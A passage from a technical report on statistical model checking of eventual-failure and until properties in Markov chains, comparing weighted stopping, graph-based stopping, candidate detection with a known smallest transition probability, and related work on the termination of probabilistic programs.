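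A run survives *n* steps with probability at most $(1-s)^n$, so every run ends with probability 1 on any system, including those where graph-based stopping fails. For the chain with probabilities $1/3^i$, weighted stopping estimates the true value of about 0.44 without bias. It also works for the counter that goes up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3, although none of its infinitely many states is dead.

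### The price of the weights

The weights make the samples more variable. The number of runs needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to the variance, which is the average of the squared samples minus the square of their average. The weight enters the squared samples twice, while the random stopping cancels it only once. For the three-way chain with *s* = 0.1, the average square is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}0.9^n\cdot 0.4^{\,n-1}\cdot 0.1\cdot 0.9^{-2n}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.9}\right)^{n-1}=\frac{0.1}{0.9-0.4}=0.2.$$

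Subtracting 1/36 leaves a variance of 0.172. Plain samples of 0s and 1s have a variance of 1/6 × 5/6, or 0.139, so weighted stopping needs about 24 per cent more runs.

For any other stopping probability *s* below 0.6, the average square is 0.1/(0.6 − *s*). At *s* = 0.5 it is 1, which makes the variance about seven times that of plain samples. At 0.6 or above, the sum diverges and the variance is infinite. The estimate is still unbiased, but rare runs with very large weights contribute much of its expected value.

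A small stopping probability avoids this but makes the runs longer. The tester cannot recognise the dead state, so a run that enters it continues until the random stopping ends it. With *s* = 0.01, the variance is 0.142, close to the plain figure, but the average run takes 83 steps instead of about 8. The best compromise in this chain is a stopping probability of about 0.35, which gives the same precision as 0.1 with less than half the total steps. But the tester needs to know the chain's probabilities to work that out.

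### The eigenvalue condition

For a finite chain with constant probabilities, the limit on *s* depends on the subdominant eigenvalue $\lambda$, which also governed the choice of a cut-off. It should be calculated from the undecided part of the chain, meaning the states that a run can visit while the goal is still ahead of it and reachable. In the long run, the chance of first reaching the goal at step *n* shrinks roughly like $\lambda^n$. The squared weights, after one cancellation, grow like $(1-s)^{-n}$. The variance is therefore finite exactly when

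$$s<1-\lambda.$$

In the three-way chain, $\lambda$ is 0.4, which gives the limit of 0.6.

Younes and colleagues state the condition in terms of the second-largest eigenvalue of the whole transition matrix. This is too loose for chains with several closed components, because each component contributes an eigenvalue of 1. For example, splitting the dead state of the three-way chain into two, each entered with probability 0.25, doesn't change the estimate or its variance, but the matrix then has the eigenvalue 1 at least twice. If the tester counts repeated values, the second-largest eigenvalue is 1 and no stopping probability is small enough. Using only the undecided part avoids this problem.

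The condition is hard to check because the eigenvalue is as hard to compute here as it was when choosing a cut-off. In the slow chain, $\lambda$ is 0.99994, so *s* must be below 0.00006. A tester who chose 0.00003 would get a variance of about 0.31 and runs averaging about 30,000 steps, but would have no reason to choose such a small number after seeing only a short simulation.

Younes and colleagues point out that ordinary numerical model checkers have the same difficulty. PRISM, for example, solves the equations by repeated approximation and needs about $\ln\varepsilon/\ln\lambda$ rounds to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.005, this is 6 rounds in the three-way chain and about 88,000 in the slow one. Since $\lambda$ is unknown, these programs use rules of thumb to decide when to stop, so they offer no formal guarantee either. The accuracy of graph-based stopping doesn't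 depend on $\lambda$, although its runs take longer when $\lambda$ is close to 1.

There was no general condition for infinite systems, and Younes and colleagues left that question open, but individual cases can be solved by hand. For the chain with probabilities $1/3^i$, the variance is finite when *s* is below 2/3. For the counter, it is finite only when *s* is below about 0.057, so a stopping probability of 0.1, which is harmless in the three-way chain, gives the counter an infinite variance. With *s* = 0.05, the counter's variance is 0.375, compared with 0.25 for plain samples.

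### Why the confidence interval is only approximate

The weighted samples have no fixed upper limit, so the tester can't use the sample-size formula from Hoeffding's inequality, the Clopper-Pearson interval or the usual sequential test. Younes and colleagues use a procedure that Chow and Robbins published in 1965. The tester keeps adding runs and stops at the first *n* for which

$$\frac1n+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x_n)^2\le\frac{\varepsilon^2 n}{a_n^2},$$

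where $x_i$ are the samples, $\bar x_n$ is their average and $\varepsilon$ is the half-width of the interval. The number $a_n$ depends on the confidence level and approaches 2.576 for 99 per cent. The left side is the observed variance plus 1/*n*, an addition that prevents the procedure from stopping immediately when the first few samples are equal.

The guarantee is *asymptotic*. If the variance is finite, the chance that the interval contains the true value approaches the stated confidence level as the half-width shrinks towards zero. At any practical half-width, the chance may be below that level. Younes and colleagues say it can be lower for normally distributed samples and tends to be higher for 0s and 1s. They did not know whether it would be lower or higher for weighted samples, and left this to future experiments.

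On the slow chain, the procedure can give a very wrong answer if *s* is too large. With *s* = 0.1, a run reaches the failure state with probability 0.00009. Suppose the tester wants 99 per cent confidence and a half-width of 0.005. If every sample is 0, the observed variance is also 0, and the rule stops after 516 runs. There is about a 95 per cent chance that all 516 runs miss the failure state, in which case the tester would report a failure probability of 0 ± 0.005, when the true value is 1/6. The tester would see no sign of the error in the data, because all the samples agree.

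Meeting the eigenvalue condition doesn't fully solve the problem. In the corridor chain, 10 per cent of runs fail at once and another 40 per cent fail only after passing through 1,000 states. Its $\lambda$ is 0, so any stopping probability below 1 gives a finite variance. But with *s* = 0.1, a run survives all 1,001 steps with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so the tester will see only the immediate failures and report a risk of about 0.1 instead of 0.5. The variance is finite but has about 46 digits, and the interval becomes reliable only after far more runs than anyone could simulate.

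In both chains, the missing runs are long ones that end in failure, so leaving them out understates the risk. Weighted stopping therefore gives no dependable upper bound on the probability of eventual failure unless the tester can put a limit on how much the long runs contribute. Being unbiased doesn't help, because the frequent underestimates are balanced, on average, only by enormous overestimates that practically never occur.

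### The 2010 experiments

Younes and colleagues compared graph-based stopping, weighted stopping and two numerical methods from PRISM on two models in which events happen after random waiting times. For a question without a time limit, only the order of events matters, so each model reduces to an ordinary chain of steps. For the sampling methods, they allowed a 1 per cent chance of error in either direction and set a half-width of 0.005.

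Graph-based stopping was tried with both a fixed sample size and a sequential test. The fixed size for these settings is 105,967 runs. The sequential test only checks whether the probability is above or below a given threshold, so it can stop much sooner when the true probability is far from it.

The first model was a modified polling system. One server visits *n* stations in turn and handles a message if one is waiting, but in the modified version stations can break down for good. The question was whether station 1 is served before station 2 with probability at least 0.4. If both stations break down before either is served, the simulation never ends. A model with 16 stations has about a billion states, and one with 24 has close to 10¹³.

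The numerical methods were much faster on small versions but slowed down quickly as the model grew. With 16 stations, PRISM needed more memory than the computer's 8 gigabytes. Graph-based stopping with the sequential test did best on the large versions. The true probability was close to 0.5, far from the threshold, so the test needed only about 1,200 runs on average. Weighted stopping came second, ahead of graph-based stopping with the fixed sample size, probably because the procedure of Chow and Robbins adapts to the observed variance. That procedure needs about 66,000 runs for unweighted samples with a probability near 0.5, and this figure does not account for the weights. Weighted stopping also used the least memory, and its memory use did not noticeably grow with the model.

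The other model was two queues in series, each with room for *n* messages. The question was whether the probability that the second queue fills up before the first is at most 0.03. Weighted stopping was the fastest method on this model because the graph search took far longer than in the polling system. The sequential test needed only 446 runs, but as the model grew, the search eventually took up most of the total time, so the saving in runs mattered less.

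For the second question, 446 is exactly the number of runs that the sequential test needs if none of them satisfies the property. The true probability must therefore have been far below 0.03, which made the question easy, and the correct answer was "at most 0.03". A method that missed every success would have given the same answer, so the experiment could not have exposed the kind of underestimate that occurs in the slow chain, although it is good evidence about speed.

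The choice of *s* also relied on extrapolation. For the polling system, Younes and colleagues computed the eigenvalue for models with up to 12 stations and set *s* to 0.0001 for all sizes. In the queueing model, the eigenvalue approaches 1 more quickly as the queues get longer, so they set *s* to 1/(*n* + 2). These choices may well be right for the larger models, but nobody had checked them on those models.

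### Later timings of both methods

Daca and colleagues later ran both methods on a wider set of models, with a stopping probability of 0.0001 throughout. Neither method was consistently faster, as this selection from their results shows.

| Model | States | Weighted stopping | Graph-based stopping | Share spent on the graph | Numerical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds, an anonymity protocol | 68 million | 340.0 s | 4.0 s | 1.9 s | timed out |
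| NAND, a fault-tolerant circuit | 67 million | 370.2 s | 148.2 s | 144.2 s | timed out |
| Bluetooth device discovery | 569,000 | 50.2 s | 284.4 s | 281.1 s | 261.2 s |
| Bounded retransmission protocol | 40 million | 17.2 s | 824.4 s | 789.9 s | timed out |
| Artificial chain with slow escape | 41 | timed out | 513.6 s | 11.3 s | 2.0 s |

The number of states is a poor guide to how long the graph search takes. Crowds and the retransmission protocol have similar numbers of states, but the search took 1.9 seconds for one and 13 minutes for the other. After the search, the simulations usually took only a few seconds. Weighted stopping was slow on Crowds, probably because a run that enters a dead state continues for another 10,000 steps on average before random stopping ends it.

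The artificial chain has only 41 states, and the numerical method solved it in two seconds. Graph-based stopping took more than eight minutes, nearly all of it on simulation. Daca and colleagues built this family of chains to have large eigenvalues, so runs take a very long time to settle, and knowing the graph does not shorten them.

Weighted stopping gave an odd result on another artificial family. It took 218 seconds with about 4,000 states and timed out at 40,000, but finished in 5.4 seconds at 400,000. The timings alone don't explain the sudden drop, but it would be expected if the largest chain had become so long that almost every run stopped before reaching the goal. The samples would then all be 0, and the procedure of Chow and Robbins would end almost at once with a wrong answer.

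### Solving small parts of the chain exactly

By 2015, researchers had proposed enough algorithms for unbounded until properties to warrant a critical survey. Daca and colleagues were by then looking for a way to stop runs without using the graph. *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until* instead uses the graph more, combining simulation with exact calculation.

The algorithm simulates a run until few states remain reachable from the current one. It then extracts the small chain formed by those states, called a *flower* in the paper, and calculates the exact probability of satisfying the property from the current state. The run contributes this probability to the average instead of a 0 or a 1. For example, if a run in a large model entered a copy of the three-way chain, the algorithm would record 1/6 and stop. This avoids the random variation that further simulation would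 add, as well as long simulations of runs that circulate in a small part of the model, such as a copy of the slow chain.

Searching for flowers takes time, so the program does so at only a random 1 per cent of the states it visits. Because the set of reachable states can only shrink as a run goes on, once the program finds a flower it can use a binary search of the states already visited to find the earliest one that qualifies. It stores the results for later runs and questions about the same model. A rough comparison of the computation required led to a maximum flower size of about the square root of the number of states, or 1,000 for a model with a million states.

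*The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until* reports that, in tests on randomly generated sparse chains, 700 runs of its algorithm gave about the same accuracy as 1,000 ordinary runs. The algorithm was faster than ordinary simulation when the number of states reachable from each state was known in advance. It was slightly slower when it had to compute these numbers during the test, though it sped up over three successive questions about the same model. The 30 per cent reduction in runs was observed on these random chains, but the paper's accuracy theorem covers only the full number of runs.

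The theorem also has a gap. It gives the usual margin of error for the unbounded property, but the algorithm still cuts runs off at a maximum length. A run that finds no flower and reaches no decision by then counts as 0. The proof relies on the fact that ordinary simulation treats such a run the same way, so the new algorithm is at least as accurate. This comparison is fair, but ordinary simulation with a cut-off is biased, so being at least as accurate does not guarantee the stated margin.

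The corridor chain has 1,003 states, so a flower can have at most about 31. With a limit of 200 steps, a run in the corridor never gets near enough to the end to find one, so the algorithm gives the same underestimate as a plain cut-off. Graph-based stopping would use the graph, which the tester already has, to let these runs continue until they fail.

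## 2014–2017: stopping when only the smallest transition probability is known

Graph-based stopping requires the whole transition graph, and weighted stopping is dependable only if the tester can limit how much the long runs contribute. Fixing the run length in advance requires only the number of states and the smallest transition probability $p_{\min}$, but the runs are then far too long to simulate. Daca and colleagues credit this bound on run length to a 2014 paper by Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues. Their own method does not need the number of states. The tester watches each run for a set of states that the run keeps revisiting, and stops the run once it has visited every state in the set so often that it would probably have left by now if the set had an exit.

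The tester needs only a positive lower bound on $p_{\min}$, not its exact value. For a chemical system, this bound may come from known limits on reaction rates. For a model written in PRISM's language, a program can read it from the source text without building the states. Every simulation starts from the system's initial state. This is less demanding than the 2005 method of Sen and colleagues, which started side runs from whatever state the main run had reached.

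### Candidates

To apply the method, the tester draws a graph of the run so far, with a node for every state visited and an arrow for every move observed. If the current state belongs to a group of nodes that can all reach one another, and no arrow leads out of the group, that group is the run's *candidate* for a closed component. A single state qualifies only if the run has moved from it directly back to itself.

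Daca and colleagues illustrate this with the path *s, t, u, t, t, u, t, u*. After the first three entries there is no candidate, because the run has not returned to any state. The fourth entry, *t*, closes a loop, and {*t*, *u*} becomes the candidate. By the end of the path, the run has made four moves from *t* and two from *u*, all within the set. A candidate is a *k-candidate* if the run has made at least *k* such moves from each of its states, so {*t*, *u*} is a 2-candidate here.

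A candidate can turn out to be wrong. If the run now moves from *u* to a new state *v*, the graph has an arrow out of {*t*, *u*}, so that set stops being a candidate. If the run later returns from *v* to *t*, the larger set {*t*, *u*, *v*} becomes the candidate. In a finite chain, the last candidate on a run is a true closed component with probability 1, but the tester cannot directly see which candidate is last.

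### The bound on a missed exit

Suppose a set *K* is not closed. Then at least one of its states, say *t*, has a transition to a state outside *K*, and the run takes this exit with probability at least $p_{\min}$ each time it moves from *t*. For *K* to become a *k*-candidate, the run must move from *t* at least *k* times without taking the exit. The moves from *t* are independent random draws, so for a run that starts in *K*,

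$$\Pr(K\text{ becomes a }k\text{-candidate})\le(1-p_{\min})^k.$$

The bound does not depend on the size of *K*. A larger set may have more exits, which only makes a run less likely to miss them all. The proof uses just one exit from one state, but the tester doesn't know which state that is, so the run must make *k* moves from every state in the set.

The condition that the run starts in *K* matters. In their 2015 preprint, Daca and colleagues instead considered all runs that visit some chosen state of *K* at some point. In the 2017 journal version, they start the run at that state and thank Manfred Jaeger of Aalborg University for finding a mistake in an earlier form of the lemma. A small chain shows the problem. From state *a*, the run moves to *b* or leaves for good, each with probability 1/2, and *b* always leads back to *a*. Every run from *a* that ever visits *b* must have avoided the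 exit on its first move, so it begins with the path *a, b, a*, which makes {*a*, *b*} a 1-candidate. Among these runs, the probability that {*a*, *b*} becomes a 1-candidate is therefore 1, although the bound is 1/2.

The same selection occurs whenever a tester notices a candidate, because a run that had already left the set would not have produced one. Daca and colleagues therefore count only the moves made after the candidate appears. From then on, the run behaves like a new run starting inside the set, so the bound applies. If the run makes at least *k* of these later moves from each state in the candidate, the candidate is a *strong k-candidate*. In the path above, the run makes only one move from *u* after {*t*, *u*} appears, so the set is a strong 1-candidate, even though it is a 2-candidate by the ordinary count.

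### A run with many candidates

One run can pass through many false candidates, and the tester could stop too early at each one. If the tester required the same number of visits for every candidate, the total chance of a mistake would grow with the number of candidates. Each new candidate either contains earlier ones or shares no state with them, so a chain with *N* states can produce at most 2*N* − 1 candidates on one run, but the tester does not know *N*.

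The solution is to demand more evidence from each successive candidate. The tester allows an error of $\delta/2$ for the first, $\delta/4$ for the second and $\delta/2^i$ for the *i*-th, much as Sen and colleagues divided their allowance among the states of a run. Setting $(1-p_{\min})^{k_i}$ equal to $\delta/2^i$ and solving gives

$$k_i=\frac{i-\log_2\delta}{-\log_2(1-p_{\min})}.$$

The allowances add up to $\delta$ however many candidates appear, so the chance that a run stops at a false candidate is at most $\delta$.

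For $\delta$ = 0.001, the formula requires about this many visits to each state, not counting those before the candidate appeared:

| $p_{\min}$ | First candidate | Second candidate | Tenth candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 79 | 131 |
| 0.01 | 756 | 825 | 1,377 |
| 0.000001 | 7.6 million | 8.3 million | 13.8 million |

For small $p_{\min}$, the first candidate needs about $7.6/p_{\min}$ visits per state, and the requirement grows by about $0.69/p_{\min}$ with each further candidate. A closed component with 1,000 states and a $p_{\min}$ of 0.01 therefore takes at least 756,000 steps to confirm.

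The steady increase is not necessary, because any list of allowances that adds up to at most $\delta$ would be valid. An allowance of $\delta/(i(i+1))$ for the *i*-th candidate would make the counts grow only logarithmically. With a $p_{\min}$ of 0.01, the hundredth candidate would then need about 1,600 visits per state instead of 7,600.

A small $p_{\min}$ is harder to avoid. Daca and colleagues say it often does not depend on the size of the system, but some of their test models are exceptions. In the *herman* models, processes arranged in a ring toss coins at the same time. With 17, 19 and 21 processes, the smallest probabilities are $2^{-17}$, $2^{-19}$ and $2^{-21}$. Each additional process doubles the number of visits required. Any system in which many parts make random choices at once can have the same problem.

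### A missed exit and an absent exit

The bound means that the run would probably have taken an exit if one existed, but it does not imply that there is probably no exit. Daca and colleagues treat these two claims as the same in their introductory example, where a run has had four chances to take a possible exit of probability at least 0.01. They conclude that the set is closed with probability at least $1-0.99^4$, or about 4 per cent, and that around 500 visits to each state would give 99 per cent confidence.

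The proof establishes only that a run misses an existing exit 500 times with probability at most $0.99^{500}$, or 0.66 per cent. Whether the set is closed is a fixed fact about the chain, so the tester can give it a probability only by knowing beforehand how common closed sets are. Suppose that, of 10,000 sets a tester might examine, 9,900 have an exit of probability 0.01 from one state and 100 have none. After 500 visits to each state, about 65 of the sets with exits will pass the test because no run has taken the exit, and all 100 closed sets will pass too. About 39 per cent of the sets that pass therefore have an exit.

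The same confusion arises when interpreting a single run. When the method records a 0, Daca and colleagues say that the run has entered a closed component without the goal with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their theorem only bounds the share of all runs that receive a wrong 0. The share of 0s that are wrong can be much larger. In the earlier line of ten states, a run advances with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the start, and every run eventually fails. With $\delta$ = 0.001, slightly fewer than one run in 1,000 stops early at a false candidate and receives a 0. All of these 0s are wrong, even though the theorem's bound holds and the estimate is close to the true failure probability of 1.

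An estimate based on many independent runs needs only the limit on all runs, so this mistake does not affect the main result. It would matter to someone who observed one long run of a deployed system, counted 756 visits to each of its states, and declared it 99.9 per cent certain never to fail.

### An upper bound on failure

When the question is whether a run ever reaches a goal, only the 0s can be wrong, as in the 2005 method. If *x* is the true probability and *y* is the probability that the method records a 1, then

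$$x-\delta\le y\le x.$$

If the goal is a failure state, the method can miss a failure but cannot report one that did not occur. A tester must therefore add $\delta$ to the upper confidence limit for *y* to get an upper limit for the probability of eventual failure, while the lower limit needs no change. For example, 299 runs without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that *y* is at most 1 per cent. With $\delta$ = 0.001, the tester can conclude with the same confidence that the system eventually fails with probability at most 1.1 per cent.

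More runs don't remove this extra 0.1 per cent, but the tester can reduce it by choosing a smaller $\delta$. This takes little extra computation, because the visit counts grow only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. To claim that the eventual-failure probability is at most one in a million, a tester could set $\delta$ to one in ten million and simulate about 3.3 million runs without a failure. With a $p_{\min}$ of 0.01, the first candidate on each run would need about 1,670 visits per state instead of 756. The main computational burden would then be the number of runs.

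In a hypothesis test, the allowance for missed failures narrows the gap between the two claims the test must separate. Daca and colleagues used a margin of 0.01 and a $\delta$ of 0.001, which leaves 0.009. On several models, their test needed 243 runs on average, compared with 219 for graph-based stopping, which has no such error.

In the earlier three-way chain, $p_{\min}$ is 0.1, and without a graph this method stops a run after about 75 visits to the dead state. The average run lasts about 65 steps, compared with fewer than two when the tester can recognise the dead state and 13,800 under the advance bound. In the corridor chain, a run passes through 1,000 states on its way to failure without returning to any of them, so it never produces a candidate in the corridor and the tester lets it continue until it fails. The estimate is close to the true value of 0.5, whereas a short cut-off and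 weighted stopping both gave about 0.1.

The slow chain takes longer to check because its $p_{\min}$ is 0.00001. A run that enters the dead state usually spends another 830,000 steps there before it stops. At ten million steps a second, 18,445 runs take about 22 minutes and give a sound estimate of the 1/6 risk. With the advance bound, a single run would require about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ steps.

All of these results depend on a correct $p_{\min}$. In the chain with a hidden exit of probability one in ten billion, a tester who assumed that no transition was rarer than 0.01 would stop after about 756 visits to each state and report half the true risk. With the correct figure, the tester would need about 76 billion visits to each state. A later part of this report covers how a tester can establish $p_{\min}$ for a system whose workings are unknown.

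### Results on test models

Daca and colleagues built the method into PRISM and timed it in the same tests as weighted and graph-based stopping. They allowed 15 minutes and 5 gigabytes of memory per test, and averaged the statistical results over five repetitions.

| Model | States | $p_{\min}$ | Candidate detection | Weighted stopping | Graph-based stopping | Numerical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
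| eql(20,20), contract signing | 1,719 trillion | 0.5 | 31.4 s | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| gridworld(500) | 750 million | 0.001 | 5.8 s | 109.4 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| nand(70,5), fault-tolerant circuit | 67 million | 0.02 | 6.8 s | 370.2 s | 148.2 s | timed out |
| tandem(2K), queues in series | over 1.7 million | 0.000049 | 3.4 s | 72.4 s | 62.4 s | 59.4 s |
| brp(10K,10K), retransmission protocol | over 40 million | 0.01 | 89.2 s | 15.8 s | timed out | timed out |
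| herman(21) | 10 billion | 0.00000047 | 570.0 s | timed out | 505.2 s | 1.4 s |
| Slow-escape chain | 37 | 0.5 | 58.6 s | timed out | 23.4 s | 2.0 s |
| Slow-escape chain | 39 | 0.5 | timed out | timed out | 74.8 s | 2.0 s |
| Chain ending in rings of 500 states | 6,002 | 0.5 | 431.0 s | 218.6 s | 3.6 s | 1.2 s |

Candidate detection did best on huge models whose runs quickly enter small closed components. The contract-signing model has 1,719 trillion states, but its size hardly matters because its only closed component is a single state. *Tandem* and *gridworld* have closed components of hundreds of thousands of states, which should suit the method poorly. They were still fast to check because nearly every run reached the goal and ended before the tester had to confirm a component.

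Daca and colleagues attribute the slow result on *herman* to an apparent bug in PRISM's sampling engine, which affected all the statistical methods. The tiny $p_{\min}$ does not explain the delay. The formula would require about 16 million visits to each state, but the runs averaged only 46 steps, so they must have ended by reaching the goal. Graph-based stopping took 505 seconds on the same model, and the graph search accounted for only 0.1 seconds of that.

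Weighted stopping was faster than candidate detection on *brp* because it cut nearly every run short. This makes its advantage less clear-cut, since it would have missed a failure that usually came late. The weighted runs lasted about 10,000 steps on average, the length expected from a stopping probability of 0.0001 if no run ends in any other way. With candidate detection, the average was about 62,000 steps. Run lengths also explain the odd 5.4-second result on the artificial chain with 400,000 states, where weighted runs averaged 9,939 steps and those with candidate detection about 200,000.

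The simulation-based method timed out after 15 minutes on the 39-state slow-escape chain, although the numerical method solved it in two seconds. Runs in these chains keep falling back, and each added state roughly doubles the number of steps they take to settle, from 141,000 with 37 states to 537,000 with 39. The longer runs alone would account for only about four minutes on the 39-state chain, so something else, perhaps the processing of candidates, must also have slowed the program.

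Daca and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected running time, proportional to the number of runs, the required visit count, the size of the largest closed component, and the longest average time a run takes to get from one state of a component to another. In the worst case, this travel time grows exponentially with the size of the component, which is better than exponential growth in the size of the whole model but can still make the method impractical. If the last of the ten states in the line led back to the start instead of to failure, the chain would be one closed component, and a run would reach its last state only about once in a billion steps. Confirming the component would take over 100 such visits, or about four hours per run at ten million steps a second.

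### Properties of the whole run

Reaching a goal is a simple property because a finite piece of the run can prove it. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) can also express properties that depend on the whole infinite run, such as "every alarm is eventually followed by a reset". A finite piece of the run can't confirm this property, because another alarm may come later, or refute it, because the reset may still come.

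To check such a formula, a program first translates it into a *deterministic Rabin automaton*, a finite device that reads the run one state at a time and records what matters for the formula. For the alarm property, the automaton needs only two memory states, "an alarm is waiting" and "no alarm is waiting". The program then simulates the system and the automaton together as one larger chain, whose states each pair a system state with a memory state. This chain has the same $p_{\min}$ as the original because the automaton makes no random choices.

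In the combined chain, a run eventually enters a closed component and visits all its states again and again. The automaton has pairs of sets (*E*, *F*), and a component satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, it contains a memory state from *F* and none from *E*. For the alarm property, *E* is empty and *F* contains "no alarm is waiting", so a component satisfies the property if it has any state in which no alarm is waiting. The tester waits for a strong enough candidate, inspects it, and records a 1 or a 0.

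This means the error can go in either direction. A tester who stops at a false candidate may have seen only states in which an alarm is waiting, and record a violation although a rare reset would have come. A recorded violation therefore no longer proves that one occurred. The tester can also miss a violation if the false candidate has no alarms but a rare transition leads from it to a permanent alarm. The recorded probability can be up to $\delta$ too high or too low, so the tester must widen the interval by $\delta$ at both ends.

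The runs also can no longer stop early, because the tester has to confirm a closed component every time. For *tandem*(2K), this means about 155,000 visits to each of more than 501,000 states, or at least 78 billion steps per run. Simulation took 3.4 seconds on this model for a simple goal but timed out for an LTL formula, which PRISM's numerical method finished in 221 seconds. Simulation also timed out on *Herman*(21) and a smaller *gridworld*, which the numerical method solved in 2.0 and 110.4 seconds. Simulation kept its advantage on models with small components. It took 7 seconds on the contract-signing model and 90 on the largest retransmission model, while the numerical method ran out of memory on one and out of time on the other.

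Daca and colleagues extend the method to *mean payoff*, the long-run average of a reward attached to each state, such as the share of time a machine is out of order. The tester must then estimate the transition probabilities inside the component, which takes far more visits than confirming that the component is closed. With their settings, a five-state component with a $p_{\min}$ of 0.5 needs about 305,000 visits to each state to estimate the average, but only about nine to rule out an exit. Křetínský's *Survey of Statistical Verification of Linear Unbounded Properties* (2016) covers statistical methods for mean payoff, until properties and LTL, including methods for systems in which some choices have no fixed probabilities.

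### Memory and what the tester must see

An ordinary simulator needs to store only the current state. Candidate detection also requires a record of the run, so that the tester can detect a return to an earlier state. The program of Daca and colleagues stores the sequence of strongly connected sets on the run and a visit count for each state in the current candidate. This avoids rereading the whole run at each check, but the record still grows with the number of different states visited. A closed component of 501,000 states requires 501,000 counts. The mean-payoff test on *herman*(21) exhausted the available 5 gigabytes of memory.

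To save time, the program looks for candidates only once every 1,000 steps. This does not affect the guarantee, but it can make short runs longer. It probably explains why runs in the largest model of the anonymity protocol Crowds averaged 824 steps, while graph-based stopping needed 110.

The tester must also be able to tell whether two states are the same. A simulator can compare every variable in the model, but someone testing a physical device may see only a few indicator lights. Two different states could then look identical, and the tester would count visits to one as visits to the other. *Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems* (2023) deals with such systems.

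A tester who also knows how many different successors each state has can stop much sooner, because seeing them all proves that not even a rare transition is missing. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019), which computes lower and upper bounds for a wider class of systems, compares results with and without this information. In a retransmission model with 229 states, the true probability of the event was 0.0004. The upper bound was 0.194 when the program was given only $p_{\min}$, and 0.0023 when it was also given the number of successors. On a chain of 41 states with a true value of 0.7, $p_{\min}$ alone gave bounds of 0 and 1, which exclude nothing, and adding the number of successors narrowed them only to 0.109 and 0.987.

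## Programs that may never halt

The method of Daca and colleagues depends on a run settling into a closed component, but a run of a program with unbounded variables may never do so. A *probabilistic program* is an ordinary program that can also make random choices. In *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, Kaminski and Katoen (2015) study a small language for such programs, with assignments, loops and random choices between two continuations.

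A program *halts almost surely* if its halting probability is 1, or equivalently if the "probability mass of all its diverging runs is zero" (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2017, *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination*). Such a program may still have runs that never end. For example, a program that tosses a coin until it gets heads would run forever if every toss came up tails, but the probability of that is zero.

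Checking whether a system ever fails can be turned into checking whether a program halts, as Katoen (2018) points out for reachability in general in *Probabilistic Programming*. A tester makes the program halt as soon as it fails, and replaces every other way of halting with an endless loop. The new program then halts with the same probability that the old one eventually fails, so anything that makes the probability of halting hard to bound from above does the same for the probability of failure.

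### What halted runs can establish

Observed halts give a lower bound on the halting probability. If 500 of 1,000 runs halt before a cut-off fixed in advance, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower limit of 0.469 with 97.5 per cent confidence, whatever the program or cut-off. The other 500 runs might all halt later, so the upper limit is 1 unless the tester has other information about them.

Three random walks show how much this can matter. They are versions of the earlier counter, which starts at 1 and halts at 0, with different probabilities *p* of a step up. The equation for the halting probability becomes

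$$h=(1-p)+p\,h^2,$$

whose solutions are 1 and $(1-p)/p$. The smaller one is again correct. The table also gives the share of runs still going at three cut-offs.

| Upward probability | Halting probability | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.501 | 0.996 | 8.14% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 7.96% | 0.80% | 0.08% |

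With an upward probability of 2/3, a run that halts takes three steps on average. Practically every run still going after 100 steps will run forever, because its counter has usually climbed far above 0. The probability that a counter at *n* ever reaches 0 is $h^n$, which is about one in a million for *n* = 20. A tester who knows the rule of the walk can therefore count these long runs as non-halting, with a tiny, known error.

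The fair walk, with an upward probability of 1/2, halts with probability 1, but the share of runs still going after *n* steps is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, so halving that share requires runs four times as long. The mean halting time is the sum of these shares over all *n*, which is infinite. A program can therefore halt almost surely without having a finite mean halting time. *Modular Verification for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs* (2019) notes that a finite mean does imply almost-sure halting.

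Sampling can still be possible in practice when a program's expected running time is infinite, though the running time is unpredictable. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) go a little too far in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* when they say that an infinite expected running time prevents sampling altogether. In half of all experiments with 18,445 fair walks and no cut-off, the longest run takes more than 450 million steps, or 45 seconds at ten million steps a second. In one experiment in a hundred, it takes more than two trillion steps, or about two and a half days.

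### Two walks that look alike

With a cut-off of 10,000 steps, simulations barely distinguish the fair walk from the walk with an upward probability of 0.501. In 18,445 runs, a tester would expect about 147 unfinished runs from the fair walk and 187 from the other, and chance typically moves each count by 12 to 14. A tester who knew that the program was one of these two walks could make a reasonable guess. With an upward probability of 0.5001, one run in 2,500 never halts, but the expected count is about 151, only four more than for the fair walk.

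Longer runs help for any given walk. After a million steps, the walk with *p* = 0.501 has five times as many unfinished runs as the fair walk. The cut-off must be on the order of $1/(2p-1)^2$ steps, which is 250,000 for *p* = 0.501 and 25 million for *p* = 0.5001. Since *p* can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, no single cut-off works for every walk.

The unfinished runs also differ greatly in their chances of halting later, though the tester sees the same "not yet" result for each. Of the runs still going after 10,000 steps, all will eventually halt in the fair walk, about 60 per cent will halt when the upward probability is 0.501, and almost none will halt when it is 2/3.

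Weighted stopping, which ends runs at random and gives successful ones extra weight, avoids the cut-off but has the same difficulty. The largest stopping probability that keeps the variance finite falls from about 0.057 for the walk with probability 2/3 to about 0.000002 for the walk with probability 0.501. For the fair walk, any positive stopping probability gives an infinite variance, because the weights grow exponentially with the length of the run while the chance of halting at a given step shrinks only slowly.

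The walk halts almost surely if and only if its upward probability is at most 1/2, so someone who can read the source code doesn't need simulation to tell whether it does, but there is no such simple rule for programs in general.

### How hard the general question is

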